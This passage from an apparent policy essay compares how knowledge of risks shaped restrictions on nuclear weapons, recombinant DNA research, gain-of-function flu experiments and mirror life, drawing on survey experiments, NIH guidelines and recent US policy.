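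The norm did not exist from the start. In 1953 official American policy was to treat nuclear weapons as being as available for use as other munitions, and the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained that a false distinction had set them apart. Public alarm about fallout after Bravo made that distinction much harder to remove. Knowledge of the effects probably contributed to the taboo, although Tannenwald gives much of the credit to the people who campaigned on the issue.

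Critics reply that leaders had practical reasons to hold back in all these wars. In Korea the United States had to save its bombs for a possible war with the Soviet Union, which was allied with its enemies. During the Vietnam War, physicists including Freeman Dyson studied for the Pentagon what small nuclear weapons could achieve there. They concluded in 1967 that the bombs would do little against soldiers scattered through forest, and that American bases would be much better targets if the Soviet Union gave the other side similar weapons. The political scientist T. V. Paul therefore prefers to speak of a tradition of non-use, which leaders uphold because breaking it would damage their country's reputation and encourage others to do the same.

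How long the non-use of nuclear weapons lasts depends partly on why leaders refrain. A leader who considers the weapons unthinkable will not use them even when they would work best, but one who refrains because the tradition of non-use is useful may drop it when the military advantage is large enough.

### What survey experiments found

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this directly in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They gave a representative sample of several hundred American adults an invented news story in which the terrorist group al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria. The president could destroy the laboratory with nuclear or conventional weapons, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The researchers varied only how likely the conventional attack was to succeed:

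| Chance of success, nuclear attack | Chance of success, conventional attack | People who preferred the nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | about 19% |
| 90% | 70% | about 39% |
| 90% | 45% | about 51% |

Most respondents avoided nuclear weapons when they offered no advantage, but half chose them when they doubled the chance of success. In that second scenario, about 77% said they would approve if the president had already ordered the nuclear attack. Opponents mostly worried that a nuclear attack would encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. That concern fits Paul's tradition better than a taboo.

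Sagan and Valentino made the choice much harsher in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), again with several hundred Americans. In their story, Iran sinks an American warship, killing 2,403 people, and the United States invades. The president can either press on to Tehran and lose 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to force a surrender, killing 100,000 civilians. About 56% preferred the bomb. In a version where the bomb would kill 2 million civilians, 48% still preferred it.

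Respondents were somewhat less willing to support a nuclear attack than a conventional one. When conventional bombing would kill the same 100,000 civilians, 67% preferred it to the invasion, 11 points more than preferred the nuclear attack. In another version, which included the option of a peace deal that would leave Iran's religious leader with a ceremonial role, about 40% still preferred to drop the bomb.

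Americans came to approve less of the atomic bombings of Japan, but they were still willing to choose a similar attack when a hypothetical scenario put American soldiers at risk. In September 1945, about 54% told pollsters that dropping the bombs on two Japanese cities had been right, and another 23% wished the United States had dropped many more before Japan could surrender. When Sagan and Valentino repeated the question in 2015, the figures were about 28% and 3%. That question alone would have suggested that Americans had become much more cautious.

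Other researchers have challenged how much these results prove. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020) repeated the Iran experiment and found that support for killing civilians fell when they first asked people to think about law and ethics. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells (2021) found that people became less willing to use nuclear weapons after reading in detail what they do to victims. This is direct evidence that learning about consequences can increase caution, but Koch and Wells measured opinions minutes after the reading, so their study cannot show how long the effect lasts. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022) also found considerable support for nuclear attacks in Britain, France and Israel, so the original result was not peculiar to Americans.

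Leaders, who decide whether to use nuclear weapons, may be more cautious than the public. Reid Pauly (2018) examined records of Cold War games in which American officials and officers acted out crises, and found that the players were generally very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The surveys therefore don't refute Tannenwald's account of what leaders did, but they do suggest that a leader who wanted to use nuclear weapons could find public support, so the norm depends heavily on a few people. Eighty-one years without nuclear use is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a nuclear war could have started by mistake. Nielsen mentions two occasions when a single Soviet officer may have prevented one.

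### Growing arsenals and the theory of nuclear winter

Arsenals show no sign of having shrunk as the effects became better understood. The approximate numbers of warheads, leaving out retired ones for 2026, were:

| Year | What scientists had learned by then | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Fallout could spread over a wide area | 1,700 | 150 |
| 1963 | Strontium-90 had reached children's teeth and milk | 28,000 | 4,000 |
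| 1986 | Smoke from burning cities might cool the planet | 23,000 | 40,000 |
| 2026 | | 3,700 | 4,400 |

The most recent figures come from the Council on Foreign Relations, by way of Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*.

The last of these discoveries came partly from Paul Crutzen, the ozone chemist. In 1982 he and John Birks pointed out that fires after a nuclear war could fill the atmosphere with enough smoke to block much of the sunlight. The next year Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues used a simple climate model to estimate the effect, which they called nuclear winter. They found that temperatures in the interior of continents might fall to between −15 and −25°C for weeks after a 5,000-megaton war. Even 100 megatons might cause severe cooling if the bombs set fire to cities.

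Their model left out the oceans, which keep the land warm, and the winds, which move the smoke. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that a model with both produced much milder cooling, closer to a "nuclear autumn". They still thought this cooling could ruin harvests in countries far from the war. Scientists continue to disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere for years.

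The prediction of nuclear winter gave neutral countries a stronger reason to object to other countries' wars. It also weakened the idea that either superpower could gain by striking first, since the smoke could cause famine in the attacker's country too. It had much less effect on weapons policy. Carl Sagan argued for cutting arsenals below the level that could cause climatic disaster. The US defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told Congress in 1985 that the findings supported his department's existing policy of modernising its weapons and developing missile defences.

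Weinberger's reply shows why knowledge of harm has so little effect on possession. When a regulator learns that a chemical could cause a larger loss L, the benefit B stays the same, so the regulator accepts a lower chance of harm. But a government that keeps nuclear weapons to deter attack benefits from the fear of what they can do, so a study that makes nuclear war look worse raises B as well as L. Someone who trusts deterrence can therefore accept every finding about fallout and smoke and still want to keep the weapons.

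The large cuts came later and mostly for other reasons. If knowledge of the effects had been the main cause, they should have started decades earlier. Mikhail Gorbachev did say in retirement that studies of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to him, and the Soviet arsenal began to shrink a few years after the studies appeared. But he also faced a failing economy and wanted better relations with the West. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty to cut long-range weapons, START I, in 1991, and both arsenals shrank fastest around the end of the Cold War, when the science had changed little. South Africa, the only country to build nuclear weapons and then give them up, dismantled its six bombs as the threats on its borders receded.

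### Arms control after New START

The cuts also stopped when rivalry returned. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) describes New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the war in Ukraine kept them from resuming. The treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

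Putin had offered to keep respecting the main limits while the two sides negotiated, but Trump refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Trump's government wanted a new agreement that also included China. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal as key obstacles to extending the limits. Neither obstacle concerns the weapons' effects on people or the climate. France also plans to enlarge its arsenal.

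China had a little over 600 warheads through 2024, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030 (Tang, 2026, *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*). China has refused to negotiate three-way cuts with the United States and Russia because their arsenals are so much larger, and a freeze would preserve their lead. China also relies partly on secrecy to protect its smaller force from a surprise attack, so Beijing sees the inspections that would reassure Washington as dangerous.

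On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated the statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which Reagan and Gorbachev first made in 1985. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not set a date for it. They did not announce any talks on limiting their arsenals.

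The leaders evidently know how destructive the weapons are. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that before the meeting Trump said a country needs only about ten of them, but that deep cuts would be hard for him. Any government that cut its arsenal alone would be taking a risk. Companies competing to build AI describe the same problem when they discuss slowing down. More research on the effects of nuclear war cannot solve this problem, because it does not show a government what its rivals will do.

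New START's terms made its limits harder to keep than the Montreal Protocol's controls on CFCs, which stay in place unless members vote to change them. New START had an end date and allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021, so its limits would lapse unless both countries agreed on something new. They let the limits lapse without any study suggesting that larger arsenals were safer.

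Some restraint has outlasted the treaty. The United States and Russia still carry out Cold War measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war, including warning each other before certain missile launches, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. China also told the United States about its missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, though it did not have to. These warnings make a war by mistake less likely without requiring any government to give up warheads.

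## Recombinant DNA: restrictions relaxed after research

Biologists restricted recombinant DNA research before anyone had shown that it was harmful, and relaxed the restrictions as they learned more about it. Of the eight cases, this is the clearest example of learning opening options.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In a typical experiment of the 1970s, they took a small loop of DNA called a plasmid out of a bacterium, cut it open with an enzyme and inserted a piece of DNA from another species. They then put the loop back into a bacterium, which copied the loop every time it divided. The foreign DNA usually made up less than a thousandth of the bacterium's total DNA, according to Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983). That small addition could make a bacterium produce human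 insulin, and some biologists feared that it might also make a bacterium dangerous.

### The moratorium and the Asilomar meeting

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One of his students described the plan at a workshop, and the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). Biologists usually copied DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium with strains that live in the human gut. If bacteria carrying a tumour virus's genes escaped from a laboratory, they might spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment.

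Three years later he and ten other scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would join the DNA of animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that could copy itself. They admitted in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

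In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind physical and biological barriers, and that a few experiments were too dangerous to attempt with the facilities they had. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that protection should be greater at the beginning and change as assessments of the risk changed. They also recognised that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected.

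The participants were therefore holding back partly because they expected to learn more, in line with the irreversibility argument. A year later, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer explicitly compared microbes with chemicals, saying that a government can stop DDT production but nobody can recall a microbe that has escaped and is multiplying.

### The 1976 guidelines

In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed rules. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, lists six kinds of experiment that they barred:

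- using DNA from the more dangerous disease agents, such as Lassa virus, or from certain tumour viruses
- deliberately inserting genes for very powerful toxins, such as botulinum toxin
- using DNA from plant diseases in ways likely to make them more severe or able to infect more species
- releasing any organism that contains recombinant DNA into the environment
- giving a microbe resistance to a drug if it was not known to acquire that resistance naturally and this could make the drug less useful
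- growing 10 litres or more of a culture whose recombinant DNA was known to make harmful products, unless the NIH's advisory committee made an exception.

For everything else, the NIH required two kinds of containment. Physical containment ran from P1 to P4. A P1 laboratory followed the ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for some operations, and P3 laboratories kept the air pressure low so that air flowed inwards. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets.

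Biological containment relied on microbes that would not survive an escape. The lowest level, EK1, used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, with plasmids or viruses that did not spread easily. For EK2, biologists had to weaken the bacteria or the plasmids further, for example by making the bacteria depend on nutrients available only in the laboratory. Tests had to show that the inserted DNA had less than a one in 100 million chance of surviving elsewhere. EK3 required the same result from tests in animals.

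The more closely the DNA's source resembled humans, the stricter the containment, since a human cell might respond to the genes and the tissue might contain a virus that infects people. For random fragments of DNA inserted into K-12, Singer gives these minimum levels:

| Source of the DNA | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys and other primates | P4, or P3 with EK3 | EK2, or EK3 with P3 |
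| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Fish, frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Most plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |

In January 1977 nobody had yet developed an EK3 system, so biologists could work with fragments of primate DNA only in the few existing P4 laboratories.

These rules reversed the burden of proof that Robert Kehoe had defended for leaded petrol. At a public meeting on the draft in February 1976, the philosopher Daniel Callahan argued that scientists had no duty to do the research but did have a duty to do no harm. According to the annotated *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, he wanted to give the benefit of the doubt to the "worriers", and found the guidelines reasonable by that standard. The NIH had little data to reassure the worriers, and acknowledged in its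 *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) that confidence in the guidelines rested essentially on scientists' judgment.

The original guidelines, with their precautionary default, bound only research that the NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies soon adopted them, but Congress passed none of the 16 bills on recombinant DNA introduced in 1977, so no national law bound private companies. Some towns made their own rules. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a halt to all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a board of residents studied the question. The board included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA at the start. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony,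 the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed.

### Experiments on the risks

Much of the early fear depended on what would happen if someone swallowed *E. coli* K-12. Biologists had grown the strain in laboratories since the 1920s, and it had become poorly suited to life in the gut. Even when people and calves swallowed billions of the bacteria, far more than anyone would take in by accident, K-12 did not usually settle in their intestines. But some of the bacteria came out alive, so they might have had time to pass a plasmid to hardier bacteria in the gut.

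In June 1977 experts on intestinal bacteria and infectious disease reviewed this evidence at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. They agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Many of the molecular biologists who had raised the alarm knew little about how bacteria cause infections. To cause one, a bacterium has to survive in the body, attach to tissue, resist the immune system and spread to someone else. One added gene was very unlikely to give K-12 all these abilities.

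The NIH also tested the fear about tumour viruses directly. At the meeting in February 1976, Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, had urged the NIH to do the most worrying experiments in its most secure laboratories. Wallace Rowe, an NIH virologist who had also called for tests, ran one with Malcolm Martin and other colleagues. They chose polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in newborn rodents, because a very small amount infects a mouse and people do not appear to catch it.

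The researchers inserted the complete DNA of the polyoma virus into plasmids and put these into a weakened strain of E. coli K-12. They fed the living bacteria to mice or injected the mice with them, and later tested the animals' blood for antibodies to the virus. None of the mice became infected.

This result would mean little if polyoma DNA could not infect mice at all, so the team also gave them the DNA without any bacteria. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) reports that injecting less than a thousandth of a microgram could infect a mouse, although the DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus. Mice that ate much larger amounts of DNA stayed healthy. The test could therefore have detected the danger, unlike the 1925 study of men who drove on leaded petrol.

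The researchers also put polyoma DNA into a virus that infects bacteria, with less reassuring results. When they included two copies of the polyoma DNA, joined end to end, injections infected some mice, probably because a mouse cell could cut one complete set of polyoma genes out of the pair. Critics saw this as a new way a tumour virus might spread. But the recombinant form was still far less infectious than polyoma itself, so it was safer for biologists to handle.

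These experiments tested only one kind of danger. They did not show, for instance, what would happen if bacteria in someone's gut began to make a human hormone. In 1979 some scientists still objected that the NIH was relaxing its rules while many of the questions raised at Falmouth remained unanswered.

The rules had also slowed the research that could justify changing them. The guidelines required P4 containment for this kind of work with animal viruses, so the polyoma team needed one of the country's most secure laboratories to test whether that level of security was necessary. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, writes in his memoir that the restrictions agreed at Asilomar "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". Almost universal exposure had made the harm from leaded petrol harder to measure, whereas caution delayed the evidence on recombinant DNA. That delay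 lasted only a few years, and nobody was harmed during it.

### Relaxation from 1978 to 1982

In December 1978 the NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted those it considered least hazardous. Under a new procedure, anyone could propose further revisions, and the advisory committee discussed them in an open meeting after the public had at least 30 days to comment. According to Talbot, the NIH then revised the guidelines about every three months until August 1982. As with the Montreal Protocol, a regular procedure made the rules easy to change, but here most of the evidence was reassuring, so most of the changes loosened them.

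The committee had started with 14 scientists. By the end of 1978 it had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. People other than molecular biologists therefore had a part in the relaxations that followed.

In 1980 the NIH allowed biologists to do most experiments with K-12 in a P1 laboratory, and soon afterwards it exempted most of them from its guidelines. K-12 was the host in most recombinant DNA experiments, so the guidelines no longer restricted most of the field. In 1982 the NIH also dropped its outright bans. Scientists could now propose the experiments it had barred, although the most worrying ones still needed special review and approval.

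The 10-litre limit on volume mattered most to industry. Companies voluntarily asked the NIH for permission to exceed it, and the agency approved large-scale production of human insulin, growth hormone and interferon. Talbot reports that by 1983 scientists had made millions of different recombinant DNA clones in thousands of laboratories without demonstrating any actual hazard.

In 1980 and 1981, some of the scientists who had organised the Asilomar meeting supported proposals to abolish the advisory committee and make the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson relaxed the guidelines again but kept the committee. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on it, estimates in the foreword to the memoir that Asilomar and the guidelines delayed the research by two or three years at most.

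### Why the NIH relaxed the rules

By late 1977, Berg and other signers of the 1974 letter were arguing that the evidence no longer supported their original fears. They cited agreement among infectious disease experts, the weakened strains that biologists had developed since Asilomar, and several years of research in which no accident had made anyone ill. In this account, scientists restricted research whose dangers they did not understand, studied those dangers and found that they had overestimated them.

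The historian of science Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), compares American and British policy and gives much more weight to the interests involved. Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, was founded in 1976, and two years later its scientists and their partners made human insulin in bacteria. Companies wanted to use the technique on a large scale, universities hoped to earn money from patents, and governments worried that industry would move to countries with looser rules. Britain's 1976 guidelines banned no experiments outright, so American scientists could reasonably complain that competitors were free to do work that they were not allowed to do.

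Wright also argues that the experts narrowed the question. The original concerns were illness among laboratory workers, the transfer of genes to other bacteria and damage to the environment. The discussion at Falmouth centred on whether K-12 could cause an epidemic. Some participants told the NIH afterwards that they had agreed about K-12 itself, but had not agreed that it was unlikely to pass its new genes to hardier strains. Politicians and journalists mostly heard that the experts had found the research safe.

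The order of events partly supports this argument. The NIH first relaxed its rules in December 1978, before the polyoma team published its main results in 1979 and before the NIH adopted a formal plan for assessing the risks that September. The first relaxation therefore relied mostly on expert opinion and experience. The experience was weaker evidence than it sounds, because laboratories had been containing the bacteria. If nobody fell ill, the bacteria might have been harmless, or they might not have escaped.

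But commercial pressure does not fully explain why the rules were relaxed. The Cambridge residents had no companies to protect when they decided in early 1977 that the research could continue, although both universities wanted it to. Several industrial countries relaxed their rules at about the same time, which could reflect competition for investment or scientists reading the same results. It is hard to believe that the NIH would have exempted so much of the field if the bacteria had readily infected mice with polyoma. Commercial and scientific interests probably made the NIH move sooner and ask fewer questions, while the evidence made it possible to relax the rules without causing harm.

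Later experience supports the decision to relax the restrictions, whatever the motives were. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that three decades of research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic pathogen. By then most of this work had been done with little special containment, so the record is much better evidence of safety than it was in 1978.

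### Fifty years after Asilomar

Historians and scientists returned to the case for its fiftieth anniversary in 2025. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes an earlier meeting at Asilomar, in January 1973, where scientists discussed the dangers of tumour viruses. Francis Black of Yale said there that precautions would slow cancer research, and that scientists who believed in their mission should accept some risk, even if five or ten people lost their lives. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that those killed might well have no connection to the research. Biologists were thus already debating whether safety justified slower research before they had agreed on any precautions for recombinant DNA.

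The public debate was also wider than the one at Asilomar. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the American and German debates, describes how the press was already discussing in the early 1970s whether scientists would redesign human beings. The organisers of the 1975 meeting set aside both that question and biological weapons, and concentrated on laboratory safety. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) pairs the meeting with the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month later. The Soviet Union joined that treaty but secretly used genetic engineering to develop weapons. Experiments with K-12 could show that an accident was unlikely to start an epidemic, but not what a government might do with the technique on purpose.

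Fears of accidents with K-12 turned out to be largely unfounded. The restrictions were still a sensible response to what people knew in 1975, since waiting delayed the research by only a few years and nobody could have recalled a dangerous microbe once it escaped. Scientists had stopped before they knew whether the experiments were safe, so accurate results could mainly give them reasons to start again, as in the earlier example where each option began with a 20% chance of harm. This contradicts the direction part of the ratchet claim, and the early bans did not persist either.

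The experiments on the 1974 list did not all reopen on the same terms. Biologists now routinely copy the DNA of animal viruses in bacteria, the second type of experiment that Berg's group had asked them to postpone. The first type included giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, where the danger did not depend on a guess about K-12. Biologists also do this routinely when the bacteria are harmless and the resistance is already common. But a scientist with NIH funding still needs special permission to make a disease harder to treat by giving the microbe that causes it resistance to an important drug, and separate rules for dangerous pathogens have since added more restrictions.

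## Research on dangerous pathogens and mirror life: findings that also create risks

Since 2012, scientists or the US government have three times halted experiments that could make bird flu more dangerous, and have twice restarted them. In the same period, biologists gave up plans to create mirror life, a kind of organism that nobody yet knows how to make. Both groups feared that a microbe would escape and nobody could contain it. But the flu researchers had laboratories, grants and a public health argument for continuing, while the biologists interested in mirror life had little to lose by stopping.

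### The bird flu experiments of 2011

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Much of it is harmless. The dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen (a microbe that causes disease) spread more easily or do more harm.

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people and hardly ever passes between them. By 2011 doctors had confirmed fewer than 600 human cases, but more than half of those patients had died. That year Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin made altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The researchers wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and which changes health officials should look for in wild viruses.

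In December 2011 a panel that advises the US government on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The next month, flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to such experiments (Congressional Research Service, *Mirror Life*, 2025), but the halt lasted a year.

The panel changed its mind in March 2012, voting 12 to 6 on Fouchier's paper. Its members had learned that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, and they now thought the details would help officials monitor the virus. The government had also found no practical way to give the details only to people who needed them. Both journals published the papers in full, and in January 2013 the researchers ended their halt, saying that governments had had time to review the safety rules. New knowledge had prompted the halt, but it ended without anyone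 having shown that the altered viruses were harmless to people.

### Information hazards

The result that made scientists stop had also shown that the experiment was possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it.

Bostrom distinguishes several ways that information can be dangerous. Detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, can be dangerous. A bare idea can be too, because people who know that something is possible have more reason to try it. Drawing attention to a dangerous idea can also create risk, since people may overlook it until someone warns them about it. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that his group had noticed biological weapons only after its enemies kept saying how easy they were to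 make.

The advisory panel could try to keep the data in the flu papers secret, but the idea was already public because Fouchier had described his result at a conference in September 2011. The argument over publication then made the result famous.

This is a problem for the ratchet claim, because a finding that leads careful researchers to rule out an option can also make that option available to careless ones. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg argued in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that this can happen even if nobody wants to do harm. Suppose 20 laboratories could each do an experiment that is too dangerous to do, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If better information cuts each laboratory's chance of error to 1%, the chance that at least one goes ahead is still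 18%, so the overall risk falls proportionally less than each laboratory's own.

### Whether defence needs the same knowledge

Keeping knowledge secret, or never acquiring it, can also leave people without a defence. Anthony Fauci, who then led the US institute for infectious disease research, argued in 2012 that the benefits of the H5N1 experiments outweighed the risks. He thought a pandemic was more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory, and that scientists needed such research to prepare for one.

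The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *The Fauci factor*, objects that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the experiments. He adds that virologists have never predicted a pandemic, and that the next one after the H5N1 papers came from a coronavirus. This is a strong argument against hoping to predict pandemics, but a weaker one against the more modest aim of helping officials decide which circulating bird flu viruses need the closest watching.

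Researchers also disagreed about the risk of an accident. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani based their estimate on past infections among workers in secure American laboratories, which occurred at a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have about an 18% chance of at least one infection (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). Most infections would probably not spread, but even one with a new and contagious flu could start a pandemic. Fouchier replied that the extra precautions in his laboratory made the risk far smaller.

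Lipsitch and Galvani also argued that safer experiments could provide most of the same public health benefits. If they are right, the need for defence is a good reason to study influenza, but not to make it more contagious. Whether they are right probably depends on the experiment, which helps explain why governments have found it hard to write a general rule.

### Why American policy kept changing

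The main changes since the H5N1 dispute, and their most likely causes, were:

| Date | Change | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | Flu researchers halt experiments | New knowledge, from the ferret studies |
| January 2013 | They resume | A review of safety rules |
| October 2014 | US government pauses funding | Laboratory accidents |
| December 2017 | It ends the pause | A finished review and a new approval procedure |
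| May 2024 | It announces wider oversight | The Covid-19 pandemic and a new law |
| May 2025 | It suspends funding | A change of government, after the pandemic |
| July 2026 | It replaces the 2024 policy with a funding ban | The 2025 order |

In 2014, dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have come into contact with live anthrax. The same agency had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington. None of these accidents happened in an experiment to make a pathogen more dangerous, but they showed that leading laboratories made serious mistakes, which was a good reason to raise the estimated risk of any experiment in them. The White House paused funding for research expected to make influenza or two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, more harmful or more contagious.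 The pause stopped 21 projects, although the NIH later let ten of them continue.

During the pause, consultants wrote a study of more than 1,000 pages on the risks and benefits. The advisory panel concluded in 2016 that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. The government then set up a procedure for reviewing such proposals one by one, and the NIH ended the pause. The Obama administration had written the guidance that the Trump administration put into effect, so the change of president does not explain the decision. By early 2019 the government had approved more work in both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories. Officials had learned which experiments deserved the most concern, but had not found them to be safe.

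Covid-19 revived the dispute. Some people suspect that the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan that studied coronaviruses, partly with American money. Nobody has settled where the virus came from, so the pandemic has not provided the evidence that would matter most. But it showed how much harm a pandemic can do, which was itself a reason for more caution. Congress passed a law requiring more consistent oversight. The US government cited that law in its May 2024 policy, which covered more kinds of research than earlier rules.

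That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Donald Trump signed an order suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and asking for a new policy within 120 days. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. No new scientific discovery explains why the government moved from closer review to a halt. The new administration knew much the same facts as the old one but trusted the researchers and their reviewers less.

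The replacement took more than a year. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for work that is likely to make a biological agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat, among other outcomes, if the result could seriously damage society. It explicitly counts an information hazard as a possible form of damage. An independent panel reviews borderline projects and can recommend only those outside the prohibited category. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

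In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson reads the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the prohibited categories are so broad that the country will be less able to respond to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer would rather spend money on safer facilities and better training. The ban's effect depends largely on how agencies apply the definitions. The policy gave them until January 2027 to write the rules into their grants, and keeps the 2025 suspension in force until they issue guidance and set up the review system.

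The policy does not prohibit privately funded research, although officials are considering how to regulate it. It also does not restrict scientists abroad who do not use American money. In 2012 the Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he published his paper. The World Health Organization issued guidance on risky biological research in 2022, but cannot force countries to follow it. American funding decisions have mattered so much because the NIH pays for much of the research, including the work of both H5N1 teams.

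The history of these experiments gives little support to the idea, part of the ratchet claim, that restrictions persist. The 2012 halt lasted one year, and the 2014 pause lasted about three. Congress has not put the present ban into law, so a future government could reverse it as easily as the current one replaced its predecessor's policy.

### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Chemists call this property chirality. Life on Earth uses mostly one form of each molecule. Its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. In a mirror organism, all of these molecules would have the opposite form.

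Chemists already make individual mirror molecules. The body's enzymes hardly recognise them, so they break down slowly, which makes them useful as medicines. The dialysis drug etelcalcetide, for example, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Unlike these molecules, a mirror bacterium could reproduce.

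In February 2019 about 30 biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects to the US National Science Foundation, and making mirror bacteria was one of their favourites. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), one participant, the biologist John Glass, recalls that everybody thought the idea was cool and that there was no immunologist in the room. The foundation awarded two grants worth nearly $4 million, and funders in China and Germany supported related work.

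Chemists warned as early as 1992 that ordinary life would be unable to attack an escaped mirror organism, but the prospect seemed too remote for anyone to examine closely. In 2019 Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began investigating it with money from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Three years later he described his fears to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman took the argument to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and none of them could reassure him.

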